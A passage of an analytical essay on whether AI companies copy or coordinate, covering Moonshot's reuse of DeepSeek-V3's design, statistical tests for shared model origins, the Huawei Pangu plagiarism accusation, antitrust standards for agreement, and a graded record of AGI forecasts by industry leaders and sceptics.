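Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer who worked on K2, explained the decision in a post on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Before training K2, the company tested many variants of the design in smaller experiments, and the best only matched DeepSeek's. "Should we pick an inferior but different architecture just to be different?" he asked, in an English translation. Moonshot was already taking two risks, a new training method and a much larger model, and didn't want a third.

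Moonshot changed four settings, for reasons that outsiders can check. In its experiments, adding experts improved the model even when the number in use stayed at eight. Going from 256 experts to 384 cut the computing needed to reach the same quality by a factor of about 1.15. The company also halved the number of attention heads to 64. Each head separately calculates which earlier tokens matter. With 128 heads, running K2 on very long texts would have taken 83% more computing, while the measured error in predicting text would have fallen by only about 1%. The other two changes were to use experts in all but one layer and to stop sorting them into groups.

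Liu's account is believable because a company gains little by admitting that its own ideas failed to beat a rival's, though he was proud of K2 and had reason to make borrowing sound wise. The configuration file of a later version, Kimi-K2.7-Code, also supports his account, since it still lists DeepSeek-V3's software class as its text model, according to SemiAnalysis.

Moonshot moved away from DeepSeek's design with Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which uses Moonshot's own method in most of its attention layers. K3 also has a compressed form of mixture-of-experts that is essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. That November, Moonshot borrowed from DeepSeek again by converting 24 of K3's 93 layers to DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for the model to consider.

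Other companies borrow in the same way. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that the French company Mistral adopted DeepSeek-V3's architecture for one of its large models. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes how Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's attention method with DeepSeek's sparse attention and its way of passing information between layers. Ideas move between rivals and across borders, including from an American chipmaker to a Chinese start-up.

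### Six routes to a similar design

| Route | Trace it tends to leave |
|---|---|
| Same problem and hardware | Laboratories with no contact choose features that save money or suit their chips |
| Open papers and weights | Credits in reports, leftover names in code, and matching settings soon after publication |
| Staff moves | A method appears at a new employer after somebody who knew it arrives, sometimes before anyone has published it |
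| Training on a rival's outputs | Shared phrases and mistakes, or account records with unusually many requests |
| State direction | Laboratories under one government change course after an order or a grant, while others don't |
| Agreement | Contracts, messages and meetings, or conduct that would hurt any company acting alone |

Companies can arrive at similar designs by several routes at once. Moonshot and DeepSeek both trained on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China with slower connections to comply with American export rules. Both therefore had reason to reduce traffic between chips, whatever they thought of each other's work. But the chip didn't determine every design choice. DeepSeek sorted its experts into groups partly to balance the work between chips, whereas Moonshot decided that grouping wouldn't help at its scale.

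Training on a rival's outputs is harder to detect because the new model can have a different design. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. The best evidence would be in OpenAI's account records, which outsiders can't inspect.

### A worked example

Suppose that two laboratories' models share eight features. Six are popular choices, such as mixture-of-experts layers, and a second laboratory working alone would match the first on each with probability 0.9. The other two are arbitrary settings that it would match with probability 0.05 each. Assume that a copier reproduces all eight and that the choices don't affect one another. (The numbers are invented.)

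Without copying, the laboratories would agree on all six popular features with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A copier would certainly match all six, so their agreement favours copying by only 1 / 0.53, or about 1.9 to 1. For the two arbitrary settings, the ratio is 1 / 0.05², or 400 to 1. Together, the eight features favour copying by about 750 to 1.

Someone who initially thought copying was 10% likely should raise that to about 17% after seeing the six popular features, and to almost 99% after also seeing the two arbitrary ones. Two arbitrary similarities can therefore be much stronger evidence of copying than a long list of popular ones.

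The ratio of 400 to 1 assumes that the two arbitrary settings are independent and that a copier would keep both. If one setting forces the other, the second adds no evidence and the ratio falls to 20 to 1. Copiers also make changes, as Moonshot did. If a copier kept each arbitrary setting with probability 0.7, the ratio for the pair would be (0.7 / 0.05)², or 196 to 1.

It can be hard to tell which features are arbitrary. The 61 layers in both V3 and K2 seem arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to prefer 61 to 60. Using eight experts per token seems less so, because recent models from Meta and Tencent do it too. The limit of 2,048 tokens in DeepSeek Sparse Attention is somewhere in between. Engineers like powers of two, so different teams could choose it by coincidence, but StepFun chose 512 for its own sparse attention. Tencent, Mistral and Moonshot all kept 2,048 when they adopted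 DeepSeek's method, probably because developers who borrow a design tend to keep its default settings.

### Why copying isn't coordination

Even near-certain copying is weak evidence of coordination, because a company can copy a design without anyone's agreement. DeepSeek had published V3's design and weights, and Moonshot used the design to build a competing product.

Competition law also has to distinguish agreement from similar behaviour, since rivals may break the law by agreeing to do what each could lawfully do alone. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), film distributors had each refused to supply new releases to a suburban Baltimore cinema. The US Supreme Court held that their parallel conduct didn't by itself prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the plaintiffs claimed that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories.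 The court rejected the complaint because each company could have made that choice for its own reasons.

Courts therefore look for "plus factors", such as messages between rivals or conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. Moonshot had reason to reuse DeepSeek's V3 design without any promise from DeepSeek, because it had found nothing better. But if five laboratories each finished a model and then held it back for the same three months, an outsider would have good reason to look for an agreement, since each would lose customers unless the others waited too.

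Such an agreement might be desirable, so evidence of coordination doesn't necessarily show bad motives. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking governments to help with something similar.

### Testing whether two models have a common origin

When the weights of two models are public, researchers can test directly whether one came from the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford developed a family of tests that rely on a feature of how training begins (*Independence Tests for Language Models*, 2025).

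A laboratory starts by filling a new model with random numbers. The order of the processing units within a layer is arbitrary, so a programmer could shuffle them along with their connections without changing the model's output. If a company makes a new model by further training an old one, the 57th unit in the new model will usually still resemble the 57th unit in the old one. If the two models began from different random numbers, their 57th units will resemble each other no more than any other pair of units taken one from each model. The tests measure how well the units line up and give a p-value, the probability of a match at least that good between models with separate starting points.

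Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same design as a small version of Meta's Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the main tests gave every related pair a p-value of practically zero. This is weaker evidence than 69 separate successes would be, because 66 of those pairs come from the same twelve models, all versions of Llama 2.

Whoever runs a test chooses its false alarm rate. With a cut-off of 5%, the test should wrongly flag about 7 of the 141 unrelated pairs. A cut-off of one in a million would almost never flag an unrelated pair and would still catch every related pair in the study.

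The simpler tests only work on two models of the same design, and someone trying to hide a model's origin can defeat them by reordering its units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test that first matches up the two models' units. Its results are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid p-values, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. The test still detected a descendant of Llama 2 whichever one of its 32 feed-forward layers the researchers retrained from scratch.

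In a stricter check, they trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the data. They report no false positives, but one of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which would be a false alarm at the usual 5% cut-off. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 tests, so an accuser should demand a much stricter threshold.

Comparing what models write was a poor way to tell whether one was derived from another. Meta made CodeLlama from Llama 2, but trained Llama 2 separately from the original Llama. Even so, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the original Llama's did. Similar answers are therefore much weaker evidence of copying than similar weights.

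The tests also define independence narrowly. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 should also pass as independent, because Moonshot trained Kimi K2 from scratch. The tests can detect copied weights but not a borrowed design or training on a rival's outputs, and outsiders can't run them on closed models.

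### The accusation against Huawei

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, in a paper posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, someone using the name HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to Zhang (2025).

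HonestAGI offered two main pieces of evidence. One was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how their attention parameters were distributed. The other was a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large one built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab did say it had referred to other open-source code and followed the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). HonestAGI's paper later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

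The copyright line is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which Huawei more or less admits. It is weak evidence that Huawei reused the weights, because programmers often reuse open-source code and leave the notice in place, as licences tend to require. The correlation is more serious evidence, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how high it usually is for unrelated models of similar design. Zhu and colleagues found that a raw measure of similarity became reliable only once they compared it with the values expected from shuffled copies.

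Both models' weights were public, so the tougher test, which can compare models of different shapes, would settle the matter better. The author's anonymity and the paper's deletion make it harder to question the author about the method, but they don't refute the accusation. If Huawei did take Alibaba's weights and hide it, that would suggest the two companies were not coordinating, since a partner could have asked for them.

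### Where laboratories do cooperate

Some cooperation between AI companies is public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on the safety of advanced models. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 other companies signed an open letter in July 2026 that supported open models and urged Congress not to restrict them prematurely. The signatories agreed on a message about regulation rather than AGI. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, so it had a reason to sign regardless of its views on AGI.

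In July 2025 the Chinese model developer StepFun and several chipmakers, including Huawei, announced an alliance to make Chinese models and Chinese chips work better together. This could make model designs more alike, since a model has to suit the chip that runs it. But the alliance mainly joins a model developer to its suppliers, and StepFun's model of September 2026 still uses a different kind of sparse attention from Tencent's and Moonshot's models.

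Chinese rivals also meet at events run by state-backed laboratories. In June 2024 the chief executives of Baichuan, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot and ModelBest discussed how to reach AGI at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as shown in a photograph published by The Wire China (2025). They are unlikely to have made a secret agreement on a public stage, but they could easily have picked up one another's phrases there.

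### Two Beijing institutes, two technical paths

Two laboratories close to the Chinese state took different technical approaches, which suggests that the state did not dictate their designs. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed both Song-Chun Zhu's institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion parameters. CSET reports that Zhu's institute was deliberately avoiding very large language models.

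The institute, BIGAI, still promotes his "small data" approach on its website. It is also a joint project, since it is affiliated with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its partners and funders evidently cooperate on the goal of general AI without insisting on the most popular way to reach it.

This is a strong counterexample to the idea that the state imposes one design, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of state direction. A government unsure which method will work might deliberately fund several. Johnson thinks success would let the Party-state shape how AGI systems are aligned, deployed and exported. Officials could control all of that and still leave design details, such as the number of experts per layer, to engineers.

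The US government has arguably had a more direct effect on Chinese model designs than the Chinese government has, since US export rules are the reason that Moonshot and DeepSeek trained on the H800. Yet Meta and Mistral, which those rules don't restrict, also build mixture-of-experts models, since companies everywhere want to save money on computing.

### Does similar language show coordination?

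Similarities in how company leaders talk about AGI present much the same problem as similarities in their companies' models. Barkett doubts that coordination or imitation fully explains the similarities between Altman's and Amodei's essays, because competitors have reasons to sound different.

Moonshot's engineers saw no point in choosing a worse design just to be different, and a chief executive may feel the same about a sales pitch. If investors respond to the promise that AI will cure diseases, a company that omits it to stand out may raise less money. Competitors can therefore have good reasons to sound alike without any agreement, and imitation may explain more than Barkett allows.

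The reasoning in the worked example also applies to public statements. People who write optimistic essays about AI probably often promise cures for diseases and assure readers that people will still find things to do. Two leaders who both say this are therefore weak evidence of a common source, as are two laboratories that both use mixture-of-experts layers. An odd phrase or an unexplained number in several companies' statements would be much better evidence, especially if it appeared on the same day, though the source might still be a widely read essay.

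The spread of the term "superintelligence" looks more like imitation, or a response to the same pressures, than a joint plan. Meta and Microsoft each added their own adjective to the fashionable term ("personal" and "humanist"), as competitors do when they want to join a trend while still standing out.

Leaders also disagree in ways they would not if they were following a common script. Anthropic and Nvidia publicly oppose each other on selling chips to China, and in the week Astra launched even Altman and Brockman disagreed about whether AGI was worth announcing.

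A shared position in the market can explain most of the common language. These companies all need enormous sums of money, recruit from the same small group of researchers and face the same regulators. An outsider would need evidence beyond the similar language itself to show that they had coordinated their AGI talk, such as messages between rival companies' press offices or an agreed list of terms. The private records made public by the Musk lawsuit are mostly about OpenAI, so they can't rule out coordination. But in those records, OpenAI's founders discuss DeepMind as a rival they feared, and they had trouble agreeing among themselves about what they wanted.

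## Dated forecasts: who predicted what, and what happened

Company leaders who use the same words may expect different things, and the dates they give are one way to tell. Someone who makes a forecast risks little that day, but the forecast stays on record, and after a few years outsiders can compare it with what happened and with what the same person has said since.

### What a forecast record can show

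People who work on AGI tend to predict that it will arrive soon enough to interest funders, but not so soon that a wrong forecast would quickly embarrass them. Armstrong and Sotala collected decades of AI forecasts in 2012, and AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* later corrected their figures. Of the forecasts by people in the AGI field, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away and only 8% put it more than 75 years away. For other AI researchers, the shares were 27% and 23%.

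A forecaster whose predicted date keeps sliding, so that AGI is always the same number of years away, may still be sincere. Suppose someone thinks AGI needs one more breakthrough and gives each year a 40% chance of bringing it. The chance of AGI within two years is then 1 − 0.6², or 64%, so they can honestly say "probably within two years". If a year passes without the breakthrough, they can honestly say it again. But if the 40% estimate were right, six years without a breakthrough would have a probability of only 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so by then the forecaster should doubt the estimate.

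It would be more suspicious if dates moved nearer before each funding round and drifted back afterwards, though near-continuous fundraising makes this hard to test. A forecast that the speaker made before having anything to sell is more useful, since the gain can't have caused it. (The speaker may still repeat it later because it pays.)

Bets help too, because the odds show how confident the speaker is. Someone who agrees to pay $750 if wrong and receive $250 if right should be at least 75% sure. But the odds only show this if the stake matters to the person, and $750 matters more to most professors than $1 million does to Elon Musk.

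### The record

The grades for Altman's forecast and Amodei's forecast about code come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The two academic sceptics are Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, and Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto.

| Who and when | Forecast | Interest at the time | Outcome by December 2026 |
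|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, December 2009 | "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025" | University researcher; DeepMind did not exist yet | Likeliest year missed, by his own later judgement; his range runs to 2036 |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Owner of xAI | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Head of OpenAI | Graded a miss, but he gave no test for it |
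| Dario Amodei, by March 2025 | AGI "could come as early as 2026" | Head of Anthropic | Impossible to score |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within six months | Head of Anthropic | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Chairman of Google DeepMind | Open until October 2029 |
| Song-Chun Zhu, by January 2025 | Large language models are the wrong route to AGI | Director of a state-backed institute with a rival method | Impossible to score: no date |
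| Gary Marcus, May 2022 | In 2029 AI "will not be able to" do five listed tasks | Author of books critical of current AI | Open, but probably already wrong about one task |
| Daniel Litt, March 2025 | AI "quite unlikely" to write a top mathematics paper on its own by 2030 | $750 and his professional judgement | He conceded in August 2026 |

Amodei's forecast of "as early as 2026" can't be proved wrong, because he claimed only that 2026 was possible. Fortune (2025) reported his bolder forecast that AI will surpass people "in almost everything" by 2027, but nobody has listed what that covers. Altman's forecast of superintelligence in "a few thousand days" is even vaguer, since 2,000 days from September 2024 is March 2030 and 5,000 days is June 2038.

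Sceptics also make claims of this kind. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", as Barfield reported. LeCun gave no date, and the word "just" lets him discount any success that involved another method. Zhu's claim has the same fault, although the Riemann proof counts against his reasons for it.

Nathan Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, ended the nine predictions in his October 2026 report on the state of AI with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich gave no definition, so nobody will know how to grade the prediction a year later. Benaich was stricter when he graded his ten predictions from the year before, counting one as a hit only if every condition in it came true. He gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

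### A date that slid

Musk has made many AGI forecasts. In May 2022 he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000 against the forecast. Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that by April 2024 Musk had brought the date forward to the end of 2025. Tangermann reported in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter* that Musk also defined AGI that month as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it within one to two years.

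In September 2025, Fortune reported that Elon Musk expected AI to surpass the smartest human in 2026. That December, he said xAI might reach AGI as soon as 2026, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) noted the repetition. On 31 August 2026, he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The end of his forecast period was about 20 months away in April 2024, 15 in September 2025 and 16 in August 2026.

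Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says Musk simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027 and will keep doing so as long as it raises his share prices. The wording also changed slightly, from "smarter than any one human", which compares AI with individuals, to a forecast that covers everything people do on a computer but leaves out physical work. Neither version includes a test, but the 2025 one failed by any ordinary reading. The review *2025 in AI predictions* calls it "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge.

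There is a decent case for a commercial motive. Between May 2022 and April 2024, Musk moved his predicted date for AGI four years earlier and founded an AI company, xAI, which announced in May 2024 that it had raised $6 billion. But ChatGPT was also released between the two forecasts, and it led many researchers who had nothing to sell to shorten their estimates.

Musk was also too optimistic in his private emails of 2016, when he was giving OpenAI's founders money rather than asking for it. According to Marcus, Musk said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and has said much the same every year since. He has cars to sell, so that record fits either explanation. He probably believes his dates when he gives them, but after so many misses, someone who cared about being right would have started adding a few years to his forecasts.

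Musk has never taken up Marcus's bets, which rose to $1 million in 2024 and again in 2026. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that another investor offered in April 2024 to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk's silence is weak evidence of doubt, because the money would mean little to him and accepting would give a critic years of publicity.

### A date that stayed

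Legg's forecast is the best test in the table because he put it in writing before he had a company. The surviving copy of his blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, is undated, but Al Fin's blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) discussed it the same month. Legg was then a researcher at University College London, and DeepMind was founded the next year.

He wrote that for the past ten years he had been predicting human-level AGI in 2025. After working out his beliefs more carefully, he still thought 2025 the most likely year, with an average of 2028 and a 90% chance that AGI would come between 2018 and 2036. The 2009 forecast is on record, but we have only his word for the earlier one. He may already have been thinking about a company, though there was little money to be made from AGI talk at the time. In the comments he said that most AGI researchers he knew left the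 term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank".

When a reader objected that Josh Tenenbaum, a leading cognitive scientist, strongly disagreed with such early dates, Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." His reply suggests that he wasn't making the forecast as a sales pitch.

In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to TIME. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) reported that he still gave 50% by 2028 in a September 2026 interview with the Financial Times, but for what he calls minimal AGI. By then he was Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and had commercial reasons to make a more exciting claim, yet he said that Brockman and Huang had been wrong to announce AGI that month. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI when it came. Disputing a rival's claim suits Google, but he could also have served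 the company by claiming that its own model was AGI.

Legg's forecast date has changed less than his definition of AGI. In 2009 he meant "roughly human level" AGI. He now separates minimal AGI, an agent that can do the mental work most people typically do, from full AGI, which includes inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies and would follow three to six years later (The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). The 2009 definition is close to minimal AGI, but a reader who took it to mean full AGI would say that he had moved the date to the 2030s. He does propose a test, which a system passes if it can do all the typical tasks and if teams with full access to it find no weakness after months of looking.

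A forecaster who keeps the same date may still have changed their beliefs. Someone might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. If 2026 ends without AGI, only 10 of the remaining 60 percentage points fall before the end of 2028, so without other news the chance drops to 17%. Legg has kept his estimate at 50% as his deadline has come closer, so he must have taken recent progress as evidence for AGI arriving by then.

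His reasons have held up less well than his predicted date. He thought that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the field still lacked the right algorithms, but companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. He also expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020, but they didn't until 2022.

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind with Legg, but Hassabis has changed his forecast. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he long said AGI was at least five to ten years away, then said three to five years at the start of 2026 and two to three in October. His earliest date therefore moved from about 2030 to 2029 and then to 2028. Musk postpones his date as it approaches, but Hassabis has moved his earlier, as one would expect of someone who keeps learning that AI is progressing faster than he thought. An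 earlier date would also suit his company, since a rival had just announced AGI.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis wants human-level ability across a broad range of thinking and has proposed an "Einstein Test". According to 程, the system would learn only what scientists knew before 1901 and then have to produce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 unaided. This is a high standard, since almost no human could pass. Legg expects comparable abilities in the early 2030s, several years later than Hassabis does, so the two don't seem to be repeating an agreed company position.

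### The sceptics' misses

Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, $750 to $250 that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own that Litt judged as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Those odds imply that he put the chance of AI doing so at 25% or less. He conceded less than 18 months later, when OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results from Astra (Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*).

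AI had not yet met the terms, but Litt expected it to "very soon" and said he had been wrong about the timing. His forecast was a clear miss, and admitting it more than three years before he had to is a good sign of honesty. He had thought a model would need most of a mathematician's skills to do such work, but models could make up for missing skills with superhuman strength in others.

Marcus's forecast is harder to score. His five tasks for 2029 were to follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. In November 2026 Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in a computer-checkable form. This doesn't show that it can translate any written proof, but a model that can do the former can probably translate most of them. Marcus's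 claim about proofs is therefore probably already wrong.

Marcus could still win overall, since Musk needed AI to do at least three of the five. In June 2024, two years after setting the test, Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. He presented this as a clarification, and it is a fair reading of "general", but it made the test harder for AI.

That December Marcus made a firmer bet with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier after six years. They listed ten tasks, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should have been at least 91% sure that AI would succeed. But both men promised to donate their sums whoever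 wins, so they have staked only their reputations and the choice of charity.

This list has changed too, in the other direction. After Litt complained about the proof task, they limited it to papers that build on results already in computer-checkable libraries, and AI must translate 20 out of 20. In September 2026 Marcus thought AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. By the end of November that estimate looked too low, at least for the proofs, although the judges haven't ruled.

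Marcus called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), but denied that it meant AGI, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also reports that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. The proof therefore meets neither Litt's condition that AI work alone nor Marcus's condition for a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus was also right to bet in 2024 against Musk's 2025 date for AGI.

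### Accuracy and sincerity

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Altman, Amodei and Musk each got one wrong, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged company leaders much less harshly. Over 18 months, AI progressed faster than superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), the public and AI experts had expected. Company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

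The two scorecards are compatible. The Ledger picks the loudest predictions, which are the most likely to fail, and counts those that come true late as misses. Amodei's forecast about code failed in September 2025, but five months later MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Similarly, the forecaster Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He was wrong about the year and the company, but much closer than the many experts who thought it might not happen by 2040.

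Todd's result is still little evidence of whether the leaders meant what they said. When AI moves faster than nearly everyone expects, the boldest forecasts do best, whatever the reason for making them. An executive who chose dates only to excite investors would have forecast well over those 18 months, and Litt, who had no product to sell, did badly.

If sincere leaders' forecasts came true 40% of the time and strategic leaders' forecasts 30% (both numbers are invented), accuracy would be weak evidence of sincerity. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a leader was sincere should raise that to 57% after a correct forecast or lower it to 46% after a wrong one. Accuracy would be stronger evidence only if strategic forecasters were much less accurate than sincere ones, and lately they may not have been.

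What people say about their old forecasts can be more informative. In September 2026 Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a "short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but that now it might happen. Marcus treats this as another tall story, because in August 2025 Altman had compared GPT-5 to someone with a PhD. But a PhD is far short of superintelligence, and Altman gave up the chance to say he had predicted it. He also made superintelligence sound suddenly close, two days before the launch of Astra.
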